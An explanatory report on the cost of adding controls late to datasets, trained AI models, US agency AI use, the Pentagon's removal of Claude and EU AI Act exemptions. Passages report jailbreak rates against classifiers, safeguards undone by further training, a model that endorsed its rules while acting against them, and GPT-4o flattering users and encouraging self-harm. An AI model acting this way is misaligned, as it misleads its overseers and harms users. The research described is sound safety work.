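Deletion is often the cheapest solution, and sometimes the GDPR requires it. It suited LAION, whose users didn't need any particular image, but a bank can't delete the records of 1% of its current loans. Deletion can also destroy evidence. Peng and colleagues quote Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who want researchers to be able to study datasets that have shaped systems in everyday use. An employer that deletes two years of job applications protects the applicants' privacy but can no longer test whether its software treated them fairly. Where the law allows, it could keep a copy that only auditors can open.

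Selective cleanup makes most sense when the data are in use, an error would be expensive, and the correct answer still exists somewhere. The bank can ask Brandt what it builds, and the signed contract shows how much Brandt borrowed. Such repairs may be slow, but the bank can generally make more of them with more money and staff.

A fact that nobody recorded and nobody now knows can't be recovered. Duke's researchers could not find everyone who had walked past their cameras, and Microsoft could not trace everyone who had copied its photographs. *k* has no meaning in such cases, because the late control isn't available at any price. The owner can only delete the data and collect replacements, or keep using the old data without knowing whether it should.

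Permission is the hardest thing to reconstruct. The employer can ask a past applicant today whether its software provider may use her application, but her answer won't show that the provider had permission two years ago.

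## Changing an AI model after it has been trained

When LAION cleaned its list, image generators already trained on the old version did not change. A developer who wants to remove something from a trained model can train a new model without the unwanted data, train the existing one further, or put filters around it. These options differ greatly in price and in how much they remove.

### Why there is no row to delete

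A language model learns to predict text. Training software gives the model a passage made up of tokens (words or parts of words), compares its predictions with the real text, and slightly adjusts its weights to make the right tokens more likely. If the training data include a job applicant's letter, that letter changes a huge number of weights by tiny amounts, and every later passage changes many of the same weights again. The letter's effects are therefore mixed with those of everything else in the training data, whereas a database would keep the letter in one place. The weights it changed also help the model with grammar, geography and other people's letters.

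A single letter in the training data may leave no recoverable trace in the model, but knowledge that appears in thousands of documents is a bigger problem. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude from earlier research that it is extremely hard to remove a capability once a model has it. Later training mostly affects which capabilities the model uses, so a model trained to refuse a question may still contain the answer.

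### Training a new model

Retraining is the most thorough remedy and usually the most expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) puts the computing time for training a model with 6.9 billion weights at about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $50,000. Training GPT-4, a much larger model, reportedly cost $78 million. The developer also has to repeat the later stages of training and the safety tests, and customers have to check that their software works with the new model.

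Retraining adds nothing to the cost of each use, but it is complete only if the developer finds the unwanted data among hundreds of millions of documents. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers may not discover that a data filter is faulty until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

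The change costs much less if the developer was already planning to train a new model. If the next model is due in three months, the developer can filter that model's training data and pay only for the filtering. But the harm continues for those three months, and may continue longer for customers who stay on the old model.

### Training the old model further

Further training is cheap because it needs only a small fraction of the computing used in the original training, and it doesn't make the model more expensive to use. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests or try machine unlearning, which aims to remove the model's knowledge of an unwanted subject. One well-known unlearning method, RMU, pushes the model's internal signals towards a random pattern on text about that subject, while trying to keep them unchanged on other text.

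Knowledge removed with these methods often comes back. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares unlearned models with a model that had never been taught the same facts. The unlearned models relearned the facts much faster. They also gave the correct answer a far lower probability than the never-taught model did. A model that doesn't know a fact will sometimes guess it, so avoiding the right answer this consistently suggests that the unlearned models still hold some trace of it.

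It is difficult to test whether a model has forgotten something. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that some tests give the model so much new information that they reteach it the subject, which makes unlearning look less effective than it is. Comparing the model with one that was never taught the subject helps, since the test gives both the same information. Other tests are too easy to pass. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) points out that a model can stop repeating a passage word for word and still paraphrase it.

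Unlearning can also remove too much. According to *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), existing methods often damage related knowledge, and standard benchmarks miss the damage. For example, a model that has unlearned facts about a dangerous virus might get worse at explaining a vaccine. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) therefore extended a widely used benchmark with harmless questions close to the forbidden subject and attempts to extract what the model should have forgotten.

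When a rejected applicant wants her data erased, it may have to be removed from more than the model. Many AI systems also search stored documents or keep notes from earlier sessions. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests of the model alone don't establish that information is gone from these places, or that it will stay gone after the next update.

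### Filtering early or suppressing late

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison of early and late interventions. The researchers wanted models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and tested for that knowledge with harmless questions on related topics. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They used all the data for some models and a filtered version for others.

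The filter worked in two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen", and let the other 92% or so through. A small AI model then read the flagged documents and selected which to remove. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the program had flagged.

The late safeguard was circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles the model's processing of the unwanted subject. It was applied to a model trained on all the data. On ordinary tests, the early and late methods did about equally well, and neither did much harm to general abilities.

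When the researchers trained the models again, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, over ten times more than the safeguards added after training. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, so a customer who adapts a model for ordinary office work could remove such a safeguard by accident.

The second stage of filtering used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model. If a developer trains first and decides to filter later, it has to pay for the filter and a second training run:

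*k* = (filtering + retraining) ÷ filtering

*k* is (0.83 + 100) ÷ 0.83, or about 120, when measured in arithmetic operations, but only about 8 when measured in machine time. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 chip-hours, and Tice and colleagues' figure for a model of the same size is 20,000 chip-hours, which gives (2,880 + 20,000) ÷ 2,880. The machine-time figure is probably lower because searching for keywords occupies a machine but uses little of its arithmetic capacity. Both figures leave out the staff who design the filter. Developers need them either way, so including them would lower *k* further.

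Filtering has limits too. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or a search tool found it. Circuit breaking helped here, and the two methods worked best together, but no combination withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their models were far less capable than the best of the time, and the study covered only one subject.

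They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. A model can learn a tendency from almost any part of its training data, and some models trained without toxic text were easier to provoke into producing it.

Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion weights by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Restoring the knowledge to a model treated with RMU took one-thirteenth as much training as restoring it to the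 best filtered model.

However, Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering didn't work for gpt-oss, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download. Filtering also removes data that could be useful for training. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) found that with enough computing power, models learn best from unfiltered data, because large models can learn something useful even from low-quality data. They studied filters for quality, not safety, but a developer short of text will be reluctant to discard 8% of it.

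### How early is early enough

If a safety measure has to be added before training ends, the developer still has to choose when. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The training data contained only text rated as safe until 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through, when the researchers added examples of refusals and harmful material they had rewritten to explain the danger.

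The safest starting point depended on how the models generated text. With the usual method, models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest. Starting at 0% was better when the software also discarded drafts that the model had marked as potentially unsafe. Models that never saw the harmful material were the least safe before any further training, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion about tendencies.

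Tice and colleagues found that some measures can wait until almost the end. They added invented articles and stories about AI systems behaving well to the training data, then asked their models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations. Before any later training, a model trained on this material throughout chose badly 9% of the time on the main set of questions, compared with 45% for a model trained without it. After the later training, the first model chose badly 13.2% of the time. A model given the material only in a final billion tokens, with about a tenth as much invented text, chose badly 15.2% of the time.

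A billion tokens is about 0.2% of the full run, or roughly 36 of the 20,000 chip-hours. A developer could therefore add this measure to a finished model with very little extra compute, although average scores on general ability tests fell by two to four percentage points. Choosing between two written options is also a much simpler test than carrying out a long task.

Training of this kind can be fragile at whatever stage it is done. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 110 billion weights to assign trading ships in an imaginary world. They first trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

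The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit and repeated the last stage. After this, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still showed knowledge of the rules and endorsed them about as often as before. An auditor who only asked such a model about its principles would miss the change, so a developer has to test the model's behaviour after every update.

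### A filter that became cheap

Developers can add filters around a model without changing its weights. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that read users' requests and the main model's replies, and block those that would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Their main purpose is to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its safeguards should prevent. Developers train the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed, so they can cover a new danger by changing the list and retraining the classifiers.

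Anthropic's first prototype of a system to block jailbreaks needed too much computing power and refused too many harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an improved version that added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In an automated test, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. In a later public trial, 339 people tried to defeat the system, and one found a jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions (Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

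In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the system's two classifiers with one that read each request and reply together. This cut the rate of serious weaknesses by more than half but used 50% more computing. They then had a smaller classifier screen everything and pass only about a tenth of conversations to the larger one. Finally, they did the first screening with signals the main model had already computed while writing its reply, which added almost no computing.

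| Version | Computing, compared with the previous version | Approximate addition to running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 system | – | 23.7% |
| One classifier reads both sides | 1.5 times as much | 36% |
| Small classifier screens first | 5.4 times less | 7% |
| Screening uses the model's own signals | 8 times less | 1% |

The middle two percentages follow from the reported ratios, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the final figure as roughly 1%. The new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of use. For a service that gets ten million harmless requests a day, that rate means 5,000 wrongful refusals instead of 38,000.

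The cheaper system was also harder to defeat. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found one serious weakness and no jailbreak that worked on every question. However, Anthropic was testing its own product. Skilled attackers outside its main testing programme had also completely defeated the intermediate version, though with great effort.

These classifiers are a clear case of a late control becoming cheap. A provider can put them around a finished model, and they cost about as much to run whether it adds them on the first day or a year later. A provider that waited from 2025 to 2026 would have saved most of the running cost, but only because Anthropic had already built and tested the expensive version. The waiting provider's users would also have had less protection for that year.

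Suppose a provider spends $100 million a year on running a model that would cost $78 million to retrain. The 2025 filter would cost $23.7 million a year, so retraining would be cheaper after a little over three years. The 2026 filter would cost $1 million a year and would take 78 years to cost as much as retraining.

| Late remedy | One-off cost | Added cost per use | Effect on performance | Completeness |
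|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on filtered data | A full training run | None | Little measured outside the filtered subject | High for precise knowledge, if the filter finds it |
| Further training or unlearning | A small fraction of a training run | None | Can damage related knowledge | Uncertain, because the knowledge often returns |
| Filters around the model | Building and testing the filters | 1% to 24% in Anthropic's systems | Some harmless requests refused | High for the listed subjects, but only where the filter is running |

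### Copies that the provider cannot reach

A filter protects only the service it is attached to. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it without the provider's filters, train it further and pass on the result. Anyone with a copy of stolen weights can do the same.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own computers, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from a single website.

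The provider of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the correction works only if the people who hold copies choose to install it. If 70% do, the retrofit is 70% complete, and the remaining 30% will include everyone who preferred the unsafe version. A government can order its own agencies to stop using a model, but other people's copies will keep working.

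Open weights make some retrofits easier, however. An employer that holds the weights of its hiring model can examine it, train it further or attach its own filters without waiting for the provider. Outside researchers can also find faults that the provider missed, but none of this helps with users who don't want to fix their models.

A provider can delay releasing a model's weights but can't take them back afterward, so nearly all its useful work comes before release. It can filter the training data, test how the model behaves after others have modified it, and offer limited access first. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release because the provider can still change its plans if it notices unexpected uses.

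### Which model controls to build first

The case for acting early is strongest for data filtering. With the same three-year delay and 5% discount rate as before, filtering in advance is worthwhile at a *k* of 8 if the chance of needing the filter is above about 14%. At a *k* of 120, the threshold is 1%. These thresholds apply to a developer that would have to retrain a model just to add the filter. A developer that replaces its models every few months can more easily wait, unless the model is open-weight or the harm in the meantime would be severe.

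The case for building controls early is weaker for training that shapes a model's behaviour, because developers can add much of it near the end and have to check it after every update anyway. It is weakest for filters around a model that the provider runs itself. Their *k* is close to 1, so there is little reason to build them before they are needed, except to prevent interim harm, which is a sufficient reason for the most dangerous subjects.

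A developer can also make retraining cheaper by saving copies of the model during training and recording when each part of the data was used. If the unwanted data was used only in the last 9% of the run, the developer can return to the copy saved just before that point and repeat only that 9%.

For the provider of the hiring software, such records may be more useful than an early filter. Bias in scoring is probably more like a general tendency than a precise fact, so removing a few documents is unlikely to fix it. But a model that only scores applications can be far smaller than a general language model. If the provider has kept the training data, with labels showing where each example came from, it may be able to correct the examples and retrain the whole model at little cost.

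## US agencies: adding safeguards to AI in use, or removing it

Since 2024, US federal agencies have had to add safeguards to the riskier AI they use or stop using it. This is a more direct test of retrofitting than date repairs or cookie banners, because many of the systems were in use before the rules were introduced. Most agencies have to publish a yearly list of their AI uses, so outsiders can follow some of the work.

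Shalanda Young, President Biden's budget director, set the first deadline for agencies to add safeguards to AI already in use or remove it. Her memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known as M-24-10, gave them about eight months, until 1 December 2024. Russell Vought, President Trump's budget director, replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, which set a new deadline of 3 April 2026. Neither memo exempted systems already in use, whereas the EU's AI Act exempts many of them.

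### What agencies had to add

Both orders cover AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Vought calls this high-impact AI and presumes that it includes software used to diagnose patients, identify suspects or decide on loans. Neither order covers AI in national security systems.

Young wanted agencies to start with an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, risks and data quality. They then had to test the system in realistic conditions and have someone who hadn't helped build it check the results. Once it was running, they had to monitor it, review it at least once a year, train its operators and decide which actions needed a person's approval. If the AI affected people's rights, agencies also had to check for differences in accuracy between demographic groups, tell people about decisions that went against them, offer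 a way to appeal, and let people choose a human instead where practicable.

Vought kept most of this but stopped requiring agencies to notify people of adverse decisions or let them opt out. An agency that had hurried to build an opt-out in 2024 no longer needed it a year later. Its testing, monitoring and training still counted toward compliance, so the new order made only a small part of the early work unnecessary.

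Both orders let an agency keep using AI that doesn't meet a requirement if the agency waives that requirement or decides that the use isn't high-impact after all. Vought's order also exempts pilots of limited scale and duration. Agencies generally have to publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it.

### The first deadline

Few agencies were ready in December 2024. Cate Burgan of the government technology news site MeriTalk reported that agencies had listed more than 1,700 AI uses, of which 227 affected rights or safety. Agencies had received extensions of up to a year for 206 of those 227 (91%), so at most 21 met every requirement on time.

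An agency with an extension may still have done much of the work, since it needed the extension even if only one safeguard was missing. Agencies most often asked for more time to arrange independent evaluations, deal with newly found risks and complete impact assessments. The evaluations and assessments both depend on records of how the system was built. For example, an assessment has to describe where the training data came from, which only the supplier may know. Young told agencies to ask suppliers for help, but suppliers could refuse. Missing records probably explain part of the delay.

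In autumn 2025, agencies were still reporting problems with data, computing infrastructure and a lack of AI skills, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, which describes about 20 agencies' plans. The Department of Energy used almost the same wording as the year before. Agencies listed these as obstacles to using AI rather than to controlling it, but they also need good data and skilled staff to test and monitor a system.

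Young had ruled out second extensions, so the last ones would have ended in December 2025. Vought's new deadline gave agencies four months beyond that, for a total of two years instead of eight months.

### The second deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April 2026. The answers and the agencies' published lists varied widely:

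| Agency | High-impact AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed uses | Reported full compliance, and retired four other uses or moved them back to an earlier stage |
| Labor | 1 use | Reported full compliance, and paused or ended uses that fell short |
| NASA | 1 use | Had not finished its monitoring procedures or independent review |
| State | 2 uses, after retiring a third | Gave no information about appeals for either |
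| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 1 deployed use | Had not met every requirement, and reclassified another use |
| Energy | None deployed | Reclassified both of its deployed uses |
| Commerce, Health, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Unknown | Published no update |

Veterans Affairs had by far the largest retrofit to do. In 2024, under the older definition, it listed 145 of the government's 227 AI uses that affected rights or safety. Its 90 deployed uses include AI that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. If its report is accurate, a large agency can finish a retrofit of this kind in two years and stop using only about 4% of its deployed high-impact systems.

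The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has some of the most intrusive AI, including Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to photograph people and identify them from a biometric database. DHS published nothing by the deadline. A partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days, but the department had known about the deadline for a year. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) wrote in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards.

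Counting AI uses can be a misleading way to measure how complete an agency's safeguards are. An agency that has every safeguard on nine document tools and none on a face-matching app is 90% complete by that count, but the app could account for most of the possible harm.

### Completed forms and working safeguards

Most of this evidence comes from forms that agencies filled in about themselves. Veterans Affairs completed nine fields for each of its 90 AI uses. An agency can truthfully write that it has a monitoring plan even if nobody compares the AI's findings with patients' later diagnoses. A NASA spokesperson said the proper safeguards were in place, although the agency's own list showed two were unfinished.

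An agency has to test a safeguard to find out whether it works. It could add known errors to a week's cases and count how many its monitoring catches. It could also publish how many people appeal and how many succeed. If no appeals succeed, the AI may be excellent or reviewers may be approving whatever it produces, so an outsider would have to recheck a sample of cases to tell which.

Agencies also have to pay for human review every year, and some are short of staff. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports on a conference where Rudolf Rojas, a technology and security manager at the Department of Agriculture, said his department no longer had the resources for human review. Rojas would let AI agents carry out tasks on their own if they had very few permissions and the department monitored its networks continuously. An adviser at US Customs and Border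 Protection disagreed and wanted to keep people involved.

Suppose an agency's AI assesses a million benefit claims a year, and a person needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes about 83,000 hours, or 46 full-time staff working 1,800 hours each. If the AI refuses a fifth of the claims, checking every refusal and a tenth of the approvals takes only 13 staff, but it would miss most of the claims that the AI wrongly approved.

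Reviewers' wages are a running cost, so they do little to raise the retrofit multiple. The agencies' reports to FedScoop don't show what they spent on adding safeguards, and nobody can calculate *k* without that figure. Agencies could supply some of the missing data by listing safeguards separately in the cost summaries that Vought requires.

### Reclassifying AI to avoid the rules

The Department of Energy and the EPA shortened their lists of high-impact AI by reclassifying some systems as not high-impact. Energy reclassified Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the EPA reclassified a records management system. These decisions may well be correct, since an office assistant that drafts and summarises documents is rarely a principal basis for decisions about people's rights. The agencies may have looked closely at their lists only as the deadline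 approached.

But reclassifying also improves an agency's figures without adding any safeguards. If an agency has ten high-impact uses and has finished work on six, it can go from 60% to 100% complete by reclassifying the other four. The decision to reclassify is more convincing if the agency explains how staff use the AI's output and if someone with no stake in the result agrees.

Outside reviewers can also question an agency's claim that it has no high-impact AI uses. The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small companies, had reported none. In September its inspector general told it to improve how it classifies such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

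Hiring software is a difficult case because Vought presumes it is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

Under Vought's order, AI can count as high-impact even when a person oversees the decision. If a federal agency used the hiring software from the earlier examples, it could argue that the score only supports its recruiters, who make every decision. But recruiters mostly read applications with high scores, so the software in effect decides for applicants with low ones. The agency could check this by counting how often recruiters interview low-scoring applicants.

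### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

An AI system is harder to remove when other work depends on it. In 2026 the Pentagon had to remove Anthropic's Claude on a large scale. For some time, Claude had been the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

The Pentagon's reason for removing Claude was a contract dispute, not a missing safeguard. Anthropic wanted terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But the technical work of removing Claude would have been much the same if it had failed a safety test.

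Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the ban on 27 February and allowed six months for removal. A 6 March memo, published in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, set a limit of 180 days. Only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant exemptions. To get one, a unit had to show that its work was critical to national security and had no workable alternative, and submit a plan for reducing the risk (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*).

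According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), a nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force issued its own order only on 21 May. On 9 July its research laboratory told contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but the others found out 98 days into the 180.

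In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which hosts Claude for the military, called replacing the model itself "simple." But staff then had to disconnect each integration separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Users also had to learn a new model's faults. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

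Some users resisted giving up Claude, as supporters of early oversight would expect. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Air Force Times, 2026) describes staff who delayed because they thought Claude was better than the alternatives, and others who planned to return to it after the dispute.

Early estimates for the change were much longer than six months. In Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months*, users said most of the time would go on rebuilding and rechecking the systems connected to Claude. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, thought certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months, according to Fine Day Radio's *Military resists Pentagon order to drop popular AI tool despite security concerns*.

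The Pentagon was faster. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying on 10 September that about 90% of the move off Anthropic was complete. Work on Maven, a system for analysing intelligence, had moved months earlier. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, a little over seven months after Hegseth's announcement.

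It probably helped that Claude worked mostly as a chatbot on top of existing software and could not operate weapons, so engineers had less to disconnect than if it had been running whole processes. It probably also helped that OpenAI agreed to supply a replacement within hours of the ban, and that the Pentagon approves its own systems, so its leaders could speed up the reviews. But Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a reason to present the move as a success. His 90% figure referred to the military's classified systems, not to all the software that contractors use.

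It is unclear how much performance the Pentagon lost. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, but blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, rather than the replacement models. Neither official estimated the cost of the move.

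### Finding a model inside other products

Contractors had a harder search, because their software suppliers may themselves rely on Claude. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that most vendors would find it very hard to certify that nothing from Anthropic remained in their supply chains. They might even have to look for open-source code that Anthropic had written.

A list of AI uses helps only if it shows which model each use depends on. The Pentagon counted 378 uses in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. GAO also found that the office responsible for safe AI use across the department had staffing and coordination problems, which would make a complete inventory harder to keep.

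Contractors also had to decide whether to begin the work before the courts ruled on the ban. They might have to reverse it if Anthropic won. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A contractor that had waited for the ruling would have had four days left.

Open-weight models would be harder to trace than Claude. A supplier normally needs an account to use Claude, so there are contracts and invoices to check. But suppliers can download open-weight models, including many Chinese ones, and build them into products without contacting the developers. If the government banned such a model, it would have to rely on suppliers' records or inspect their products. That could plausibly take years across a large supply chain, but the Pentagon's experience suggests that removal can be much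 quicker where staff know which systems use the model and a replacement is available.

Agencies can prepare for removal cheaply. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, and wants the department to keep several available. Vought advises civilian agencies to consider contract terms that prevent dependence on one supplier. At the National Institutes of Health, Joe Croghan's team is building shared infrastructure for applying rules to AI tools, because he thinks delay would make the job "like herding cats". Agencies could also require suppliers to list the models inside each product and update the list whenever one changes. The Air Force's contractors spent July looking for Claude, time they could have used to remove it if they had had such lists.

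## The EU AI Act: early rules, late standards and exempted systems

Unlike the American orders, the EU's AI Act sets duties for new systems years in advance and exempts many existing ones. It came into force in August 2024, two years before most of its duties for high-risk AI were due to start, so it is a good test of whether early rules save money or have to be redone. On 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to start, an amendment postponed them.

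### The high-risk duties and their new dates

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. According to AI Brief (2026), the list includes credit scoring, educational admissions and employment decisions, so it covers the hiring software from the earlier examples.

Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check their training data for errors and bias, write technical documentation, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and test accuracy and security. Before selling a system, they have to put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the requirements, and they have to monitor it after the sale. Under these duties, the provider of the employer's hiring software would supply the log, a way for a person to overrule a score, and much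 of the bias test.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and that keeping the original date risked "a significant increase in implementation costs".

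### Late standards and late authorities

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, the provider has to work out for itself, for example, how accurate a hiring system must be, and a regulator may later disagree.

The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) lists one published standard, on quality management, and describes the rest as still in development.

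The new date may also leave too little time. Under the first deadline for the standards, providers would have had about 15 months to apply them before August 2026. To have as long before December 2027, providers would have needed the full set by about September 2026.

Laura Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, thinks the debate blames standards too much. Standards are voluntary, and providers can show compliance in other ways, but the Act can't work without national authorities to enforce it. Caroli therefore considers member states' delays in setting up these authorities more important. Poland's AI office, for example, began work only on 28 October 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026).

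### Which existing systems are exempt

Article 111 of the Act decides what happens to high-risk systems already on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text. A provider of hiring software can work out its position in three steps:

1. Find the date on which anyone first sold or used this type and model of system in the EU. If it was on or after 2 December 2027, the system has to comply from the start.
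2. If it was earlier, check whether the design has changed significantly since 2 December 2027. Until it does, the system is exempt.
3. Check whether the system is intended for public authorities. If so, it has to comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design never changes.

The exemption applies to the whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy before the date can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption also covers the organisations that use the system. It does not cover practices that the Act bans, and other laws, including the GDPR and discrimination law, still apply.

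The amendment is less clear about what ends the exemption. Its preamble says that the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged", but then that a "significant change" ends it, a term the amendment does not define. This matters more for software than for machines because software changes more often. A provider that retrains its scoring model every three months on new applications can't tell from this wording whether its system is still exempt.

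### A hiring tool first sold in November 2027

Suppose a provider sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, a few weeks before the deadline. If it never changes the design significantly, it can still sell the tool to another private employer in 2032 without a conformity assessment. A rival that launches a similar tool in January 2028 must meet every requirement before its first sale.

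If the provider replaces the tool's scoring model and its method of combining scores in 2029, and this counts as a significant change, the new version has to comply in full. The provider then has to document a product it began designing years earlier, trace its training data, and add any missing logs and means of oversight. If it kept no records in 2027 because the law didn't require any, it faces much the same work as the lender that ViitorCloud described.

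| Hiring tool | Sold to private employers | Intended for public authorities |
|---|---|---|
| First sold November 2027, never redesigned | Exempt with no end date | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| First sold November 2027, significantly redesigned in 2029 | New version must comply in 2029 | New version must comply in 2029 |
| First sold January 2028 | Must comply from the first sale | Must comply from the first sale |

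All three tools came out after August 2026, so under the original timetable they would have had to comply from their first sale. The amendment therefore postponed the duties by 16 months and also gave listed systems launched during those months an exemption that may be permanent.

A company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system can become its new provider and take over the provider's duties. According to the law firm Steptoe, the original provider then has to share its technical documentation, disclose known faults and give access for testing, unless it had specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. This should make some retrofits cheaper, although the original provider may not have made all the records the new one needs.

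### The incentive to leave a design alone

An exempt provider has to count compliance as part of the cost of any significant redesign. Suppose a redesign would make the hiring tool less biased, cost €100,000, and bring in €250,000 in extra profit from sales. The provider would normally go ahead and gain €150,000. But if the redesign also ends the exemption, and compliance costs another €200,000, the provider would lose €50,000. It may then keep selling the more biased tool, or make only changes small enough to keep the exemption. Adding a control could also end the exemption if it changes the design enough.

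This incentive can greatly reduce completeness. If providers significantly redesign a fraction *q* of their exempt systems each year, the share of those systems that has to comply after *n* years is:

share covered = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

In a hypothetical case where providers redesign 30% of exempt systems each year, the Act covers about 66% of them after three years. If the cost of losing the exemption reduces the redesign rate to 10%, the Act covers only about 27% after three years. This calculation excludes public authorities' systems, which have their own deadline.

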